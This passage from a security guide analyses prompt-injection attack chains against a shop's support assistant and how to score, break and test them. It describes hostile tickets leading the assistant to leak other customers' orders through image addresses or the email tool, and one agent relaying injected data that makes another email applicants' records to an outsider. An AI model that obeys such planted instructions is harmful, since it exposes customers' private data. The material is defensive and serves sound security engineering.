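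The injection had succeeded at the first link, and a formatting problem happened to stop the rest of the chain. A tester who saw only the error would probably record that the application had resisted the injection. An attacker who learned what format the next step needed could get past the formatting problem, and Capitella later got an attack through all four calls. Testers therefore need to see the output of every model call and any parsing errors, and should record the last link that succeeded instead of a pass or fail.

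### How often a chain succeeds

The following figures are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose an attacker sends the support assistant 1,000 hostile tickets:

| Link | Chance, if the previous link succeeded | Tickets that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes: the model accepts the instruction | 0.2 | 200 |
| Display route: the data leaves through the console | 0.5 | 100 |
| Tool route: the database returns unrelated orders | 0.6 | 120 |
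| Tool route: the email tool sends them out | 0.5 | 60 |

The display route succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the tool route with probability 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06. Each probability has to be conditional on the link before it. If the tester divided the 60 emails by all 1,000 tickets and multiplied the result by the earlier probabilities, the tool route would appear to succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts.

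Adding the two routes together gives 0.16, but this counts some tickets twice. Once the model has accepted the instruction, the display route succeeds with probability 0.5 and the tool route with 0.3. If they are independent from that point on, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.13

Treating the routes as independent from the start gives 1 − 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.154, which is too high because it treats the model's acceptance of the same instruction as two separate events. Both routes fail whenever the model ignores the ticket, so they succeed together on 30 tickets in 1,000, instead of the six expected if they were independent.

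The independence of the two routes after the first link is also an assumption. The total would be 0.10 if the tool route worked only on tickets where the display route also worked, and 0.16 if the two never worked on the same ticket. The tester can avoid the assumption by counting runs where data left by either route. These figures also leave out the two mixed routes in the attack graph, such as orders leaving through the console, so the real total could be higher.

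#### Repeated attempts

If the shop closes the display route, an attacker's chance of success on one ticket falls from 13% to 6%. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is still 1 − 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.998. Twelve attempts are enough for a better than even chance.

According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) includes both attack success rate and pass@k. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that work, and pass@k is normally the chance that at least one of k attempts works. For a public ticket form, pass@k is closer to what the shop needs to know.

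Attempts may not be independent, though. Suppose one wording in five always gets past the model and the others never do. The average acceptance rate is still 0.2, but an attacker who sends the same ticket 100 times has only about a 20% chance of success, because repeating a rejected wording never works. An attacker who writes 100 different tickets still has a 99.8% chance. Testers should therefore vary the wording as well as repeat each ticket, and report the number of wordings and repeats.

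### What zero successes prove

A short test can miss a working chain. If a chain succeeds in 6% of runs, ten end-to-end runs have a 54% chance of producing no successes.

When every trial fails, the tester can still calculate an upper bound on the success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3 divided by n for all but small tests:

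| Independent trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Testers need about 300 trials, all of them failed attacks, to support the claim that an attack works less than 1% of the time. Even a 1% success rate gives an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

The bound covers only the attacks in the test, on the model and settings that the tester used. A real attacker can read the replies, work out which step failed and change the next ticket, so they may find a better attack than any in the test. Capitella similarly says that filters that scan for injections are probabilistic, so determined attackers can get past them with enough effort. The article recommends also watching for repeated violations and suspending the accounts responsible. If the shop could stop an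 attacker after five tickets, the tool route's chance of success would fall from 99.8% to 27%. But a public form may let the same person return under another name.

Results from the individual links help show how far to trust a clean test. Suppose the model accepted the instruction in 60 of 300 runs and the email tool refused the outside address every time. The shop is relying on a rule in ordinary code, which somebody can read and check. If the model accepted the instruction 60 times but never happened to request the email, the shop has only the statistical bound, and a differently worded instruction could change the result.

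### What CVSS says about chains

The usual way to rate severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by the non-profit FIRST. A CVSS base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and higher scores are Critical.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that CVSS is designed for individual vulnerabilities and has no formal metric for chains. It advises analysts to list each vulnerability with its own score and to score the chain separately. When exploiting one flaw makes it possible to exploit another, the chain's score can combine the least restrictive conditions for exploitation with the most serious impact.

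If a local user takes part, the first flaw in FIRST's example lets a remote attacker run code with limited effects. The second flaw has severe effects but requires a local account. Because the first flaw gives the attacker the local access the second needs, FIRST rates the chain as a remote attack with severe effects.

Scoring each flaw separately can delay repair of such a combination, because organisations often set repair deadlines by score. If the shop fixes High findings within a month and leaves Medium ones for later, it may postpone fixing three flaws that together expose every order. The unsafe chat display that Quarkslab found would have looked minor on its own, but two other flaws turned it into a route to an administrator's account.

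Analysts can also overrate a chain by adding harms that nobody has shown to be possible. FIRST tells them to stop at a reasonable final outcome that they are confident the attacker can achieve. If a web server reveals an administrator's password to a remote attacker, the analyst should rate only the loss of confidentiality unless the attacker is also known to have somewhere to use the password. For the tool route, the analyst should stop when the orders reach the outsider and leave out any fraud that might follow. An end-to-end test is the best evidence for where to stop.

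A CVSS base score also leaves out how often attacks happen or succeed. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The tool route would get the same base score whether it worked on 6% of tickets or 60%, unless the assessor decided that the model's resistance made the attack more complex.

### What OWASP's AI scoring system adds

OWASP has developed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, as Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, reports. It starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do:

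uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

- **F** is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They are autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents and self-modification.
- **T** reflects whether anyone has exploited the flaw. It is 1 for known attacks, 0.97 for a working demonstration and 0.5 for a theoretical flaw.
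- **M** reflects existing safeguards. It is 1 for weak or absent ones, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection that scores 8.0 in a passive reporting tool. It argues that the same flaw is catastrophic in an agent that can read the database and email the contents to a competitor. This example is a chain, but AIVSS scores findings one at a time and has no rule for combining them. OWASP does advise assessors to look for risks that arise only from combinations of agents, tools and workflows.

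AIVSS doesn't use measured success rates either, although OWASP argues that assessments of agents should shift from exploitability to probability. Its closest factor to a success rate is unpredictability, which raises the score when the model's behaviour varies more. That makes sense as a warning about weak control, but a less reliable attack can receive a higher score as a result.

### Rating the tool route

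For the support assistant, autonomy, tools, natural-language control and unpredictability score 1 each. Context, opacity and memory score 0.5, because the assistant uses a narrow set of data, keeps partial logs and remembers only the current session. The other three factors score 0, so F is 5.5. With a working demonstration and no effective safeguards, T is 0.97 and M is 1. The ratings below use these values throughout:

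| What is rated | Who could exploit it | Impact | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model accepts an instruction | Anyone who can open a ticket | A misleading draft | 5.3, Medium | 7.8, High |
| 2. The lookup returns unrelated orders | An employee, who may see all orders anyway | None | 0.0 | 5.3, Medium |
| 3. The email tool sends to any address | An employee | Unapproved messages in the shop's name | 5.3, Medium | 7.8, High |
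| The whole tool route | Anyone who can open a ticket | An outsider receives customers' orders | 7.1, High | 8.6, High |

The CVSS rating for the whole route assumes a remote, low-complexity attack that needs no special preconditions or account and relies only on an employee's routine activity. The rated impact is a high loss of confidentiality and a low loss of integrity, with no loss of availability and no harm to other systems.

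FIRST's method for combining scores takes the most serious impact from the separate ratings. None of the three links has a high impact on its own, so applying the method mechanically would give the chain a score of only 5.3. That score doesn't reflect the theft, which becomes possible only when an outsider can both direct a lookup meant for employees and send the results away, so the analyst has to rate that outcome directly.

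AIVSS now rates the first and third links High, which makes them harder to ignore. But it also gives the second link 5.3 points, even though that flaw has no impact of its own, and it doesn't show that the three links form a chain. OWASP advises against averaging scores or ranking findings within the same band, so the difference between 7.8 and 8.6 shouldn't matter much.

### Where assessors could differ

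The most important disagreement is probably over attack complexity, which in CVSS 4.0 measures the effort needed to get around defences. An assessor who counts the model's resistance to injection as a defence could rate complexity as high, which would lower the whole route's rating to Medium. OWASP rates complexity as low in its example of an injection that misuses tools, but as high in its example of one that gradually changes an agent's goal, because the second attack takes skill and repeated attempts.

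Assessors could also disagree about whether the attack is remote. FIRST rates an attack as local when one system receives the hostile data and passes it to a separate, vulnerable one. If the ticket form and the assistant are separate systems, a local rating would put the route's severity just below High. But FIRST also treats an attack as remote if it needs a network connection to collect stolen data. This attack does, so the remote rating seems better supported.

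User interaction here fits FIRST's "passive" category because the employee only asks for drafts as usual. It would be "none" if the assistant processed tickets automatically. FIRST doesn't count the attacker's own actions, but OWASP rates one example "active" because the attacker has to hold a conversation. Correcting this would raise that example's CVSS rating from Low to Medium.

CVSS 4.0 separates harm to the vulnerable system from harm to other systems, so assessors also have to decide whether the order database is part of the vulnerable system. FIRST usually treats an application and its database as one system if they share credentials. OWASP tells assessors to consider every system that an agent can reach through its tools, which could lead them to count the database separately.

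The judgement about safeguards matters most in AIVSS. Rating them as strong lowers the tool route's score from 8.6 to 5.8 and caps any finding at 6.7. OWASP reserves the strong rating for validated safeguards that work consistently, so a model that still accepts one hostile ticket in five doesn't qualify.

Scoring leaves so much room for judgement that a score is of little use without its reasoning. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to include the full string of ratings behind it, so that others can see how the assessor reached it. For a chain, the analyst should also report the score of each separate link, the measured success rate and the number of trials. The shop can then see that the tool route is High in severity and that it worked on, say, 18 of 300 test tickets.

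## Choosing where to break a chain and checking that it is broken

An analyst can break an attack chain at any link, but some fixes close a link completely while others only make it fail more often. For the online shop's support assistant, the main options compare as follows:

| Where to intervene | What it removes | Guarantee or lower probability | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filters and model training | Some cases in which the model accepts a ticket's instruction | Lower probability | Harmless tickets that the filter drops or the model refuses |
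| Handling at the sink | The console's request to an outside address | Guarantee for that sink, if the check covers every form of address | Outside images in replies |
| Tool permissions | Lookups of unrelated orders, and email to strangers | Guarantee, as far as the rule reaches | Legitimate work that involves several customers or a new recipient |
| Isolation | Other customers' data in the same request as a hostile ticket | Guarantee for whatever the barrier separates | Comparisons between tickets, and extra model calls |
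| Human approval | Any harmful step that a reviewer notices and refuses | Lower probability | Staff time and unattended work |
| Control of data flow | Tool calls that untrusted text has influenced, or that send data to the wrong person | Guarantee, if the labels and policies are right | Speed, and tasks whose next step depends on untrusted text |

Filters and training act on the link that both routes share and need no change to the tools, but their test results can overstate how well they work. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, runs agents in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments against a fixed set of attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) used a language model to rewrite each attack, telling it only whether earlier versions had worked, and tested ten defences with five models. PIGuard, an injection classifier, stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent but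 let 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeed. Some defences still protected agents, especially those that restrict what the agent can do.

Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user did not specify an action and left the agent to do whatever the content called for. An attack is therefore probably more likely to succeed when an employee tells the assistant to "deal with" the tickets than when they ask for drafts about late deliveries.

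Tool permissions have to control what encoding and parameterised queries cannot, such as who may receive an email. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. Similarly, Tallam and Miller (2025) note in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that a sandbox can contain damage from code, but that an agent with permission to send email can still send sensitive data in a plausible message.

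Restrictions like these make an agent less versatile. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes researchers who openly accept this and deliberately design agents that cannot solve arbitrary tasks.

### How CaMeL and FIDES control data flow

CaMeL (Google DeepMind, 2025) and FIDES (Microsoft, 2025) keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools, and use ordinary code to check where data came from before a tool runs.

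Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program.
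3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The privileged model never sees the email or the address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email. It attaches tags, called capabilities, that show where data came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool. It sends the reminder to a known, trusted address, and can ask the user about any other.

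The last two steps fix a weakness in Willison's earlier design, which had the two models but no tags. In that design, a hostile email could not change which tools ran, but it could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. When FIDES combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both.

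When a tool returns data with a more restrictive integrity label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or use a quarantined model to extract information from it. It can also open the variable, but then the whole conversation counts as untrusted, which limits later tool calls. If a yes or no is enough, a policy can let the planner see that answer, since a single bit is unlikely to carry an instruction.

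Two policies provide most of the protection. The first lets a consequential tool run only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to call it. The second lets a tool send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

### The tool route through FIDES

Suppose the shop rebuilds its support assistant on FIDES and an attacker hides an instruction in a ticket, as before:

1. The employee asks for drafts on the open tickets. The request is trusted, so the conversation is too.
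2. The planner calls the ticket reader. Customers wrote the messages, so FIDES hides each one in a variable. The planner sees the variable names and each customer's account number, which comes from the shop's login system.
3. The planner looks up the orders for one account number. Staff and that customer may read the result. It contains delivery notes, which customers also write, so FIDES hides it as well.
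4. The planner asks the quarantined model to draft a reply from the ticket and the orders. The hidden instruction may spoil the draft, but this model can't look up more orders or send email.

The tool route ends there, because the instruction never reaches a model with tools.

The planner might instead open the ticket to find out what the customer wants. The conversation is then untrusted, and the planner might follow the hidden instruction. If the shop treats lookups as harmless, the planner can retrieve everyone's orders. When it tries to email them to the attacker, both policies block the email, one because untrusted text influenced the decision to send it and the other because the attacker isn't allowed to read the data. Only staff and the customer who placed an order may read it, so only staff may read a list that combines different customers' orders.

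The protection depends on how the shop writes the policies. In the tests by Costa and colleagues, the email tool had to satisfy only one of the two policies, and the integrity check covered the decision to call a tool but not its arguments. A trusted plan could therefore send private data to an address taken from a ticket. The shop should require both policies and accept recipient addresses only from a trusted source.

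By default, FIDES checks tool calls but not replies to the user, so it leaves the display route open. If the quarantined model receives several tickets at once, it can put one customer's details into an image address in another customer's draft, and the console will fetch that address. Costa and colleagues say developers can check replies too. Tallam and Miller describe the same gap in CaMeL.

### What the checks cost

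In the AgentDojo tests, GPT-4o agents without a defence carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES reduced this to 21 without policy checks and to none with them, after the researchers excluded three attacks that they thought had been wrongly counted as successes.

In normal work, FIDES completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent, but the abstract of *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* omits this. The main text reports that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner under the same policies, which stopped many of the basic planner's tool calls.

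Early accounts of CaMeL were also favourable. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it performs tasks about as well as undefended agents, and Tallam and Miller report a completion rate of 67%. Two later studies reran CaMeL and found a greater loss of task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared it with a new defence on the full benchmark, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested it on the banking tasks with its policy checks on and off.

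| Test | Successful attacks | Normal tasks completed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES with GPT-4o (Costa and colleagues) | 0 | 50% | 84% without a defence |
| FIDES with o1 (Costa and colleagues) | – | 61% | 84% without a defence |
| CaMeL, all tasks (*SecureClaw*) | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) | 59 of 97 (61%) with SecureClaw |
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2, banking (Garby and colleagues) | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 32 of 48 (67%) without policy checks |

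The FIDES percentages are simple averages over the four environments. The rows use different models and tasks, so they don't rank the two systems.

Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a benchmark in which several agents work together. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. However, the tests ran CaMeL without data-flow policies, and the banking results suggest that these policies account for much of the loss when they are used.

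Garby and colleagues also built an agent, Randori, that kept its checks on and completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2. Randori's planner can mark which untrusted data the task will need to rely on before the agent reads any outside data. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Garby and colleagues also found places where CaMeL's interpreter failed to track labels, and they proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that their own interpreter prevents this class of error.

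CaMeL has two other practical limitations. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than lightweight filters and prompt-based defences. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies apply at one moment and cannot naturally express rules about a whole run. The shop would need such a rule to stop its assistant from deleting a complaint it had closed a minute earlier. Costa and colleagues say that extending FIDES to check sequences of actions would be straightforward.

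### False data in a permitted action

Labels record where data came from, not whether it is true. Suppose a customer falsely writes that a parcel never arrived. The assistant reads the ticket, looks up that customer's order and drafts a refund offer. The shop loses money even though every step complies with the policies.

Both successful attacks on Randori exploited a task of this kind. The user asked the agent to pay whatever a file described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A stricter policy would reject payment details from an untrusted file, but it would also stop the agent from doing what the user asked. Garby and colleagues found similar leftover cases in evaluations of four separate systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, and call them the "semantic limit" of information-flow defences.

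False data can also influence which steps an agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In the CaMeL version, the planner writes instructions in advance for each expected situation, and a separate model reads the screen. A deceptive web page can make that model misidentify the situation, so the agent follows a part of the plan that doesn't apply. Comparing the screen with the page's code, or checking it with a second model, makes this harder but does not guarantee safety. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

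The shop needs ordinary business controls for false claims, such as a limit on automatic refunds or a comparison with the carrier's delivery record.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a simpler test for designers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
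- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should act only under supervision, such as human approval. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but property C also includes state changes, so the rule covers a deleted complaint as well as a leak.

The support assistant has all three properties. Without A it could not read tickets, and without B it could answer only general questions. Dropping C is most practical because the assistant could still write drafts for an employee to send, but the console would also have to stop fetching outside images.

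Many useful agents need all three. An inbox assistant reads strangers' messages, has access to private information and sends replies. Meta concedes that the rule fits some desired uses poorly, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. The rule calls for supervision of agents that need all three, but it doesn't ensure that the supervision works.

In Meta's examples, a property counts as absent once a developer has limited it enough, so the rule is less restrictive than it first appears. For instance, an email agent that can write only to trusted recipients counts as lacking C. This allows more useful agents, but someone has to judge how much restriction is enough.

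### Human approval

Requiring human approval can stop an email, payment or deletion before it does harm, and the reviewer may notice something that no policy covers. An employee who sees 400 orders addressed to an unfamiliar recipient will probably refuse.

The same employee may be less careful after approving 200 ordinary replies. Willison describes how people who face constant requests start saying yes to everything, and Meta warns that users may confirm blindly. Reviewers may also see too little. If the screen shows only a request to approve a reply to a customer, they can't tell that the reply contains someone else's address.

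Data-flow control can reduce how often an agent asks for approval. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier evaluations were unfair to these systems because they counted a task as failed if it needed approval, but compared the result with undefended agents that never had to ask. Many real products ask for approval before consequential actions anyway. On AgentDojo, basic data-flow control reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed, and an agent that also planned around the policies reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

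That agent can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, but a user who misses a hostile instruction in the email has also approved everything that follows from it. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve the requests in successful, harmless runs, so their figures measure interruptions and not how well users detect attacks.

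The shop should therefore reserve approval for actions that are hard to undo. Ordinary code should build the approval screen from the tool's actual arguments, because a hostile ticket could influence a summary written by the model. The screen should show who will receive the message, whose data it contains and which ticket led to it.

### A cut for both routes

The shop can enforce either of two cut sets in ordinary code, by restricting where data goes or which data the model can obtain. Restricting destinations is harder than it looks because the attacker may be a customer. If the email tool can write only to the customer who opened the ticket, it can still send other people's orders to an attacker who opened one. Restricting the data is safer, and takes three changes:

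1. The application handles each ticket in a new model request, with no memory of earlier tickets.
2. The ticket reader returns only the current ticket. Otherwise the model could simply ask for the others.
3. The order lookup takes the account number from the customer's login, not from the model. If a ticket came from someone who had not signed in, the lookup returns nothing until an employee has verified the customer.

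If the assistant handles tickets one at a time, a hostile ticket can expose only its author's own data, whether through the console or by email. However, the assistant can no longer detect when several customers report the same fault, so the shop would need a separate report for that. This approach also takes more model calls.

The shop should also block outside images in the console and have employees approve emails, in case one of the three changes contains a mistake. It probably doesn't need CaMeL or FIDES for this assistant, because each task concerns one customer. Those systems are more useful when an agent has to combine several people's data in one task.

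This cut prevents the theft of customer data, but the ticket manager could still delete another customer's complaint. The shop should also limit the ticket manager to the current ticket.

### Patches that leave the cause in place

If the shop had responded to a leak through the display route by blocking the attacker's domain, it would have stopped the reported attack. But the attacker could have used another domain or an email just as well, because the model would still have received a stranger's text together with other customers' details.

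Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated a subtler case with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hostile instruction. CaMeL hid the instruction from the planners of the first two agents, but the coordinator included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The notification agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

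The researchers then ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately. The remaining attacks all succeeded because untrusted data from one agent became a trusted instruction to another. No attacks succeeded after the researchers separated instructions from data in the messages between agents.

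A team that looked only at the fall from 12.9% to 0.2% might have thought the problem was almost solved. To avoid that mistake, an analyst can describe the misplaced trust without naming the component in the original report, then look for the same trust in other components. For the shop, the description would be "one customer's text can influence what happens to another customer's data", which applies to the console, the email tool and the ticket manager.

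### Checking the fix

The shop should run these checks in its test copy of the assistant, using invented customers whose records contain unique phrases:

1. **Repeat the original attack.** The tester uses the same ticket, model and settings, with enough runs for zero successes to mean something.
2. **Test the new restriction directly.** The tester requests another customer's orders in the way the model would, and the lookup should refuse every time. This matters because the original attack may fail only because the model ignored the ticket.
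3. **Test the other routes.** The tester should write new tickets for all four routes in the attack graph, since Ma and colleagues showed how much a fixed set of attacks can miss.
4. **Run normal tasks.** The tester compares results from before and after the fix, including awkward cases such as a customer with two accounts. Staff who find the assistant too limited may start pasting several tickets into one request, which would undo the fix.

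The log should show which component stopped each attack. If the model used to ignore the instructions in a malicious ticket and now follows them, the lookup may still stop the attack, but the shop has lost one layer of protection.

The shop should repeat all four checks whenever it changes the model, a tool, the software that displays replies, or the assistant's instructions, data labels or policies. A new model may follow instructions that the old one ignored, a new tool may add a source of data or a way to send data out, and a display update may start loading previews where the old version showed plain text.
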